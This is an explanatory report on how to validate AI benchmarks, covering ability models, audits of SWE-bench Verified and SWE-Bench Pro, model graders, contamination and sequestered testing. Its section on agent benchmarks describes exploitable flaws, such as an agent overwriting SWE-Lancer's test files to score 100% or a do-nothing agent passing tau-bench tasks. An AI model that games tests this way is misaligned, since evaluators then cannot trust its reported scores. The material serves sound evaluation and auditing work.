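Desai and colleagues used this formula to test whether two benchmarks measure the same ability. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability per model for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked which version predicted the hidden answers better.

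Suppose one model has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in law, and another has the reverse. For a mathematics question of difficulty 1, the version with two abilities gives the first model a 73% chance of answering correctly and the second 27%. The version with one ability assigns both models an ability of about 1, so it gives each a 50% chance and doesn't show which is more likely to get the question right.

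The researchers graded the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much AUC rose when the researchers used a separate ability for each benchmark instead of one for both. A gain near zero means that one ability predicts the answers about as well as two.

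| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.0323 | 0.0319 to 0.0326 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 | 0.0019 to 0.0024 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 | 0.015 to 0.018 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 | 0.010 to 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 | 0.021 to 0.022 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 | 0.006 to 0.013 |
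| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 | 0.060 to 0.064 |

A single ability explains scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test slightly better than it explains scores on two reasoning tests, which counts against treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Scores on refusal and over-refusal tests clearly need two abilities to explain them, so the method can evidently detect a large difference. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so those that do well on one kind of test tend to do badly on the other (an average correlation of −0.42).

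The intervals are too narrow for conclusions about models beyond the 53 tested. The researchers resampled the items but kept the same models, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of models. Benchmarks have many items and few test takers, the reverse of a human exam. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item properties well.

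The Rasch model also assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Richer versions drop this assumption, but *Position* (2025) points out that they can give two models with the same accuracy different ability estimates, depending on which items each model missed.

Evaluators can use the same approach within a single benchmark. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied it to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should decline. They used the responses of 81 models to 398 items. Their best formula with one ability assigned a typical probability of about 72% to the actual outcomes of hidden items. This rose to about 77% with a formula that had three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text.

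A HarmBench score combines results from different kinds of requests, so two models with the same score may refuse quite different things. That could be one reason refusal benchmarks agree so poorly with each other.

### Factor models

Factor models apply a similar idea to whole test scores. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, starts from the standard equation

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities, or factors. L contains the loadings, which specify how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is the error peculiar to each test, such as the effect of a confusing instruction. A benchmark might load 0.8 on one factor and 0.1 on another. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should load heavily on the same factor (convergent validity), and a test of something else should load on it less (discriminant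 validity).

Kearns fitted this statistical model to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 puzzle tests from BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns therefore suspects that the factor is a proxy for size, which a developer chooses and which is not itself an ability. When he subtracted from each score what size alone would predict, the average correlation between the tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

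His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as an influence on the abilities and replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that flattens near the guessing level and near 100%. Three factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Roughly, the first covers counting and simple parsing, the second common sense and short reasoning, and the third problems with many steps.

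The curve probably broke up the dominant factor, since a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The three new factors also still rise with size. Both results count against Kearns's view that the split is evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

The new abilities predicted scores on a puzzle set left out of the fitting somewhat better than an existing method that doesn't account for test-specific error. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Kearns adds a way to separate ability, size and measurement error in one model, but it remains uncertain whether he has found the right abilities.

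### The objection from general ability

Models may have one general ability that helps with almost everything, as many psychologists believe people do. Two good tests of different skills would then rank models in much the same order, which could explain the poor separation of reasoning from knowledge even if the benchmarks are sound. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not account for this possibility.

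Several studies have found such a factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75% of the variance in scores on ten common benchmarks across 156 models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that one factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance in scores on twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 leaderboard.

The factor doesn't explain every difference between models' scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes each model by a single number that predicts its scores well. It also cites an analysis in which Burnham found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding but weak vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few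 as five models.

The strength of a general factor depends on who takes the tests, which partly answers the objection. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that tests correlate when their items vary enough in difficulty to spread out the population. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. The open models in the 56-benchmark study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a very large model will usually outperform a very small one on any task, so differences in size could make their scores correlate too.

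Size and age probably don't explain the whole factor, though. Kearns still found a substantial correlation of 0.48 after allowing for size. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for that drop, from −5.3 to 32.7 points, includes zero.

The objection therefore has some force, but it doesn't justify the labels. If a reasoning score mostly reflects general ability, it supports the claim that one model is more capable than another overall. A vendor who advertises better reasoning in particular needs more evidence. BBQ-accuracy may also track general ability rather than reasoning as such, but it would still be a poor measure of bias. General ability also can't explain why so many safety benchmarks with the same label disagree.

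Zhu tested how much a single number leaves out by predicting models' scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid or multi-step work, using the other eleven benchmarks on the leaderboard each time. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with the methods that fitted best. With methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better. The four benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

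For most purposes, one number captures most of the difference between models. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month may still care about the differences it doesn't capture.

Zhu suggests that developers of new benchmarks run both kinds of test. They would first adjust all scores for release date and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor, then check whether several factors predict its scores better than a simple average does. In his view, a benchmark that fails both tests only measures the general progress of AI again. Passing both still wouldn't show that the scores predict performance in real work, because the tests use only leaderboard data.

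Such checks require scores from many models, and item response models also need each model's result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish these results routinely, partly because they can reveal whether a score reflects formatting quirks or leaked questions. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors to collect their results and have put them online, so a developer can now run a new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the results at fairly low cost.

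## Checking the questions, answers and graders

All of these comparisons depend on accurate scores. A score only counts the answers that a grader accepted, so it will be misleading if some questions have no right answer, the stored answers are wrong, or the grader makes mistakes. An evaluator should therefore audit a benchmark before relying on it.

### How to audit a benchmark

1. Read a random sample of items. The International Network advises evaluators to do this by hand where they can. If 5% of a benchmark's items are flawed, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).
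2. Solve some items without looking at the answer key, which is the list of stored answers. Where the solver and the key disagree, a second expert decides. People who read the key first tend to talk themselves into agreeing with it.
3. Inspect the items that every strong model fails. Some are just hard, but others are impossible. Items that weak models pass and strong models fail are suspicious too.
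4. Put answers of known quality through the grader. The good ones should include the reference solution and right answers in unusual wording. The bad ones should include an empty answer, a near miss and an answer that lists every possibility. A grader for the tax assistant should accept both "$1,200" and "1200 dollars", and it should reject "not $1,200".

Only a random sample of items gives a fair estimate of how many are flawed. Checking the items that models failed finds more flaws per hour, but a larger share of those items will be flawed than in the benchmark as a whole. This difference matters when reading the audits of SWE-bench Verified, which was for years a standard test of coding ability.

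### The case of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems that users reported in 12 open-source software projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and writes a patch, which is a change to the code. A computer then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passed before and after, so it checks that the patch breaks nothing else. The patch has to pass every test in both sets.

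Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix can fail them even if it works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which users reported that a program ignored one of its settings. To pass the test, a fix had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. It removed any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, which eliminated 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole increase.

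SWE-bench Verified still contained flawed tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) checked by hand 40 of 85 tasks that none of the five top submissions had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that between 5% and 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. They thought they had judged strictly enough for this to be an upper bound.

It probably wasn't. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, the company picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

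- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of the human fix. One set of tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working patch that used any other name would fail.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. In one case, the human fix had solved three problems and the model heard about only one of them.
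- Seven tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. As a share of all 500 tasks, the 82 come to 16.4%, and the true figure could be higher because this audit did not cover the other 362. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient, since wrong patches pass those. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis by Yu and colleagues in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct patch. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong. An auditor should read some successes too. (Whether a correct patch is good enough for a project to adopt is a further question, which METR (2026), an evaluation group, put to four maintainers.)

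OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the tasks. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a comment that the human-written fix had deleted, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count of such cases, so its evidence doesn't show how many points models gained from the exposure.

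OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It had examined the benchmark partly because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Scores then started climbing again. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed seven models at 95% or more, with Claude Opus 5 first at 97%. Vals AI had by then stopped running the test on new models because the scores no longer distinguished them.

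Claude Opus 5's score of 97% means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's reviewers had described 82 of the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. Even if the model passed all 418 others, it must have passed at least 67 of those 82. It may have seen the fixes in training, or worked out the unstated requirements from the surrounding code. The reviewers may also have been too harsh. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and Claude Opus 5 led the second-placed model by three tasks.

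Epoch AI, the research group that published Brand and Denain's study, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the page still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the tasks because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. It also cuts off network access and deletes the later history of the code, so that a model can't look up the human fix.

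### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading nearby code, and then a researcher made the final decision, which led to 200 tasks being classed as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken.

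OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. That estimate could be low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. In one broken task, according to the news site The Decoder, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two. The engineers and the agents mostly agreed on the kinds of flaw, but the engineers judged the tests too lenient in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

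This audit was much closer to a full check than the one in February, largely because models can now do the first pass. Models have also become good at finding errors in other documents. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well they detect errors in policy research, and found that the best model's recall rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. But recall doesn't count false alarms, and a checker that flagged every sentence would score 100%, so someone still has to review what the model flags.

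Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the audit's results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked items, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score takes almost no extra work once the audit is done, but it needs careful interpretation. OpenAI chose its 138 tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so removing the 82 flawed ones leaves a cleaner but probably easier benchmark.

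### Flaws in tests of agents

Tests of agents can go wrong in more ways than question benchmarks, because agents work in a simulated environment and have tools they can misuse. Zhu and colleagues require a benchmark to have both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task exactly when it has the ability being tested. Leaving the answers where the agent can find them violates this requirement. Outcome validity means that the grader accepts a result exactly when the agent has succeeded, which a lenient software test fails to ensure.

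They turned this into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven fell short on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. The table lists some of these flaws, along with those in CVE-Bench, which they repaired to demonstrate the checklist.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline part) | Handles customers' requests | In 38% of tasks the request is impossible and the right result is that nothing changes | An agent that does nothing passes those tasks |
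| SWE-Lancer | Writes software features | The agent can overwrite the test files, although they are in a password-protected archive | An agent can score 100% without doing any task |
| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics processors | The grader varies the numbers it feeds in but not their arrangement in memory | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Uses websites | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a model judge accepts some empty replies | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
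| OSWorld (Chrome part) | Operates a web browser | Real websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | Attacks vulnerable websites | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | Success overstated by 32.5% |

These figures measure different things. The 31 points for KernelBench come from re-examining code that an AI system had written. The 100% for SWE-Lancer is the score a cheating agent could get, and it doesn't mean that published scores were inflated by nearly that much. Evaluators have to check models' logs to find out whether they exploit such flaws. The τ-bench result is damaging even without any cheating, because the agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

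Two simple checks would have caught several of these problems. One is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores above zero. The other is to run an oracle solver, a program that carries out the known solution, and see whether it gets full marks. Odd patterns in trial runs can also reveal problems. In CVE-Bench, agents kept succeeding at one type of attack, which made the researchers suspicious. The agents could in fact reach the target server directly, without attacking the website. After the fix, success rates fell by 10%.

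### What wrong answer keys do to a score

The most common flaw of this sort in a question benchmark is a wrong answer in the key. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%, because the grader will mark its correct answers to those questions as wrong.

Wrong answer keys do little harm at lower scores. Two models that truly get 70% and 60% of questions right will score about 66.5% and 57%, plus a few chance matches with the wrong keys. Their order stays the same and the gap is only slightly smaller.

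If 5% of a test's questions have wrong answers in the key, differences between scores above 95% carry very little information about ability. To score 97%, a model has to match the key's wrong answer on at least two-fifths of those questions. It might do so because it has memorized the key, or because it makes the same mistakes as the person who wrote it. Wrong keys can also place a weaker model above a stronger one when both score just below 95%. A model that correctly answers 99% of the questions with correct keys, and never matches a wrong key, scores 94.1%. A weaker model that correctly answers 97% of the questions with correct keys, and has memorized half the wrong keys, scores 94.7%.

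An evaluator who estimates the share of bad items can tell roughly where the scale stops being useful. Assuming that 5% of items are bad is not pessimistic, because that is the low end of Brand and Denain's range for a benchmark in which three people had already checked each task.

### When a model does the grading

Exact matching and software tests can't grade a free-form answer to a tax question. People can, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another language model. The grading model receives the question, the answer, usually a reference answer, and a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain. "Is this answer helpful and accurate?" is a poor rubric because two graders could interpret it differently. A better one for the tax assistant would ask whether the answer reaches the right conclusion, gives the correct amount to the dollar, and contains no false statements.

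The next step is to compare the automated grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample, as the International Network recommends. At least two people should mark each answer, without seeing the model's verdicts, to show how often people agree with one another. There is little point in demanding that the model agree with people more often than that. Zhu and colleagues also want evidence that the grader gives the same verdict when it marks the same answer twice.

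Say people mark 200 answers and find 120 right and 80 wrong. The grader accepts 114 of the right ones (95%) and 8 of the wrong ones (10%). It agrees with the people on 186 answers, or 93%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so evaluators often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each accepted answers at random, at its usual rate. Here it is 0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40, or about 0.52, which makes kappa 0.85.

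Kappa can drop even when the grader gets no worse. If the same grader, with the same two error rates, marks a model that is right 95% of the time, it agrees with people on nearly 95% of answers, yet kappa drops to 0.61 because there are now few wrong answers for it to catch. A grader that accepted everything would also agree with people 95% of the time, with a kappa of zero. It is better to report the two error rates separately, and the evaluator also needs them to correct the score.

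Graders can have biases that an overall error rate hides. Many favor longer answers, answers in a confident tone, or text written by the same model that is doing the grading. When comparing two answers, they may favor the first. Evaluators can test for these biases by swapping the order, or by padding a wrong answer with fluent filler, and seeing whether the verdict changes. They should also work out the grader's error rates separately for each model under test. Suppose two models are both right 60% of the time, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of each model's right answers. If it also wrongly accepts 10% of one model's wrong answers and 20% of the other's, the models will score 61% and 65%.

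### Correcting the score

Subtracting 0.10 from the score and dividing by 0.85, as in the earlier example of a measurement error model, is one case of a general correction. Let p be the true share of right answers, s the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score q is made up of right answers accepted and wrong answers accepted:

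q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers (s = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (f = 0.10), a model with a true success rate of 60% scores 0.57 + 0.04, or 61%. A model with a true rate of 20% scores 0.19 + 0.08, or 27%. The error grows from one point to seven because the weaker model gives more wrong answers that the grader can accept by mistake. A model that never succeeds would still score 10%, so a score of 10% from this grader would not refute a claim that a model cannot do the task.

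Subtracting f from both sides gives q − f = (s − f)·p, and therefore:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula converts the score of 27% back to 20%. It fails if s and f are equal, because the grader's verdicts then don't depend on the answers.

The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates were estimated. If the 10% came from 5 mistakes on 50 wrong answers, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. With s held at 0.95, a reported 27% could mean a true rate anywhere from 8% to 25%. Correcting a low score requires a larger sample of hand-marked wrong answers than correcting a high one.

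Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the error rates separately. The evaluator has the model grade a large set of answers, has people and the model both grade a smaller random sample from the same source, and adds the average difference between them:

estimate = model's average on the large set + average of (human mark − model mark) on the small sample

Suppose a grading model accepts 61% of 2,000 answers. On another 200, people accept 120 and the model accepts 122, so the model's rate is 1 point higher than theirs. Subtracting that point from 61% gives an estimate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With the 200 human marks alone, the margin would be nearly 7 points, and people would have to mark more than 500 answers to reduce it to 4.

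The saving depends on how often the grader agrees with people. If it disagreed with them on 30% of the answers instead of 7%, the basic method would be less precise than using the 200 human marks alone. The sample also has to come from the answers under test, so people have to mark a new sample for each new model.

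## Keeping test items out of training and chance out of rankings

A score can be too high even when the questions are sound and the grader is accurate. The questions may have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. The developer may also have tested many versions of the model and published only the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

### How contamination raises a score

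Developers train language models on enormous collections of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web, so the training data can include test items. The simplest kind of contamination is a verbatim copy. If a model could solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without memorization and has memorized the answers to a random fifth of them, it will score 76% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%).

Training data also contain semantic duplicates, which differ from a test item in wording but need the same solution. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for them in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish that data. The search covered everything from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger first stage. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate,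 as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MBPP and for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The researchers give one starting score for both halves.

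| Benchmark | Extra training | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

The model improved as much on the half of MuSR it had never seen as on the half it had seen. An evaluator who discovered the leak and removed the copied items would therefore see little change in the score, and might conclude that the leak had done no harm, even though the model had gained more than 20 points.

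Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 does little better than guessing on the control for MuSR, so that control might not show a real improvement, and scores on the control for MBPP rose by almost 12 points. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one kind lowered scores by more than 8 points. The worked answers used in this training came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, so Olmo 3 may also have learned from that model's reasoning.

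A second experiment used four duplicates of each copied item per 10,000 training examples, about the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. Three models, including the more recent Qwen3.5, scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models trained without duplicates. The effect is large, but the duplicates made up 5% of the training examples and the models were trained on them ten times.

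A developer can also train on questions like the test's without copying any of them. This is sometimes legitimate. A firm that trains its tax assistant on thousands of questions like its customers' has improved the product. It can fairly advertise the assistant's score on such questions, but not as evidence that the assistant reasons well about law in general.

### Looking for contamination

A developer can search its training data for text that also appears in the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters catch verbatim copies but very few paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues tried these two filters and several others on duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

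More elaborate searches also compare meanings. For its small models, *IronLLM* (2026) searched for shared five-word phrases, giving rare ones more weight. It then used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, to find reworded questions.

Outsiders usually can't search the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) used only public tools and flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test. The share reached 66.7% in philosophy. However, an even spread over 57 subjects would give nine questions per subject, so that figure may represent six questions.

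Once evaluators have a list of suspect items, they can rescore models without those items. *BenchChecker* (2026) rescored the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified this way. On tasks that take a programmer one to four hours, every submission's score fell by more than a fifth (a score of 50%, for example, would have dropped below 40%). On shorter tasks, the scores fell by less than a tenth. These drops could be larger than the effect of leakage if the leaked tasks were also easier, or smaller if training on them had also improved results on the remaining tasks.

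A marker string is a long random code that a benchmark's developers put in its files. Companies can then filter any page that contains the code out of their training data, and a model that can complete the code has almost certainly trained on such a page. But people often copy questions without the code, and a model may have learned from a page without being able to recite the code on it.

Evaluators can also compare scores on questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. If a model gets 80% of the older questions right and 70% of the newer ones, it may have seen the older ones in training, or the newer ones may be harder. An older model, trained before either set appeared, can serve as a control. If its score drops from 60% to 52%, most of the first model's ten-point drop probably comes from difficulty. This check misses old questions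 that somebody has republished under a new date.

Contamination detectors are worth testing too, and *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes a way to do it. Researchers split a collection of texts at random and train a small model further on one half. Because they know which texts the model has seen, they can count how often a detector is right.

### Writing a twin of the test

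The most careful check an outsider can make is to write new questions that match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their matching set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from a language model.

1. Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took the same number of steps.
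2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any on which the two answers differed. After a further review, 1,375 of the 2,108 problems remained.
3. The researchers removed more problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.
4. They checked the match. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

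Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that these models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They might instead have trained on cleaner data, but Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorized answers.

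Leaked questions probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign of having seen it, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. The researchers suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems, or had used GSM8K scores to choose which version to release.

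A twin can't detect a gain that applies equally to old and new questions of the same kind, as on MuSR. The leading models' scores didn't drop on the twin, which shows that they could do grade-school word problems, but practice on such problems could still have raised their scores on both tests.

Nobody seems to have published a matched twin study of late-2026 models. The nearest equivalent, in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by hiding one answer option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions about machine learning and finance than on existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had memorized some of the older items. But the new questions weren't matched to the old ones. The models also guessed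 some hidden options in questions they could not have seen, perhaps from patterns among the other options, so a correct guess doesn't prove memorization.

### Private, renewed and sequestered tests

One remedy is to keep the questions private, but testing a model over the internet usually means sending them to its developer. Although Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on questions received this way, they held back a few GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked.

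Another option is to renew the questions regularly or draw them from a growing pool, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. Renewed tests can stay public, and anyone can audit each batch after use. The difficulty has to stay constant, though, or a model could seem to get worse because June's questions were harder than March's. A computer can easily put new numbers into old problems, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

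In sequestered testing, developers submit their models to a neutral organization that holds the test data. This gives the strongest protection against leaks, but developers must trust that organization with their models.

Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from auditing them. OpenAI's engineers found the broken tasks in two coding benchmarks by reading them, and similar flaws in a hidden test could distort scores for years. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of private evaluators, which hide some or all of the testing process. Outsiders must also take such an evaluator's independence on trust. A developer that pays for a test may influence which tasks go into it. A developer that sees the questions can train on similar ones, or choose between versions of its model by their scores, without copying any questions. Evaluators can reduce these problems by naming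 their funders, stating who has seen the questions, giving an independent auditor access, and publishing old questions on a date fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues, for example, promised to release GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest.

### NIST's AITE

NIST launched a sequestered program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organizations can volunteer by contacting NIST, accepting a participation agreement, and submitting either a dataset with a task or a model that works with AITE's software interface. Data providers learn how leading models do on their task, and model providers learn how their model compares with others. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the program protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material.

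NIST's road map (2026) has four phases. In the first, NIST accepts very few additional tests and models while it works out the process. In the second, it adds a small number with more variety. It adds a large number in the third and keeps adding more in the fourth in response to new needs. NIST wants to have hundreds of tests eventually but sets no dates. It runs models in the order they arrive.

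The first three tasks involve images. By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only an unnamed "Example Model 1", and no later results seem to have appeared. Lower numbers are better on all three measures.

| Task | What the model does | Trials | Measure | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Gives the probabilities that part of an electrical diagram shows two dots, one or none (a quantum dot is a tiny structure that traps single electrons) | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
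| Human genome variant curation | Decides whether a list of genetic variants matches an image of the genome | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety events | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The genome result is worse than guessing. The two error rates are the share of correct lists that the model rejects and the share of incorrect lists it accepts, and their average would be 0.5 for a model that ignored the image. The quantum dot result may be no better than guessing. If NIST averages the squared errors over the three probabilities, a model that assigned one third to each would score 0.22 or lower. The third result is hard to interpret without knowing the weights. So far, AITE has shown that its procedure works, but it has not tested any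 developer's capability claim.

### Picking the best of many runs

Even when test questions are hidden, a developer can test many variants of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 1 point. Each variant has a 2.5% chance of scoring at least 1.96 points too high, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. On average, the best score is about 2 points too high. The bias is smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because some of the chance error is then common to all of them.

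*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, before releasing its Llama 4 models. On this website, now called Arena, visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. Like the Rasch model, it makes the chance of success depend on the gap between two numbers. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above its opponent wins about 64% of the time, and one rated 11 points above wins about 52%.

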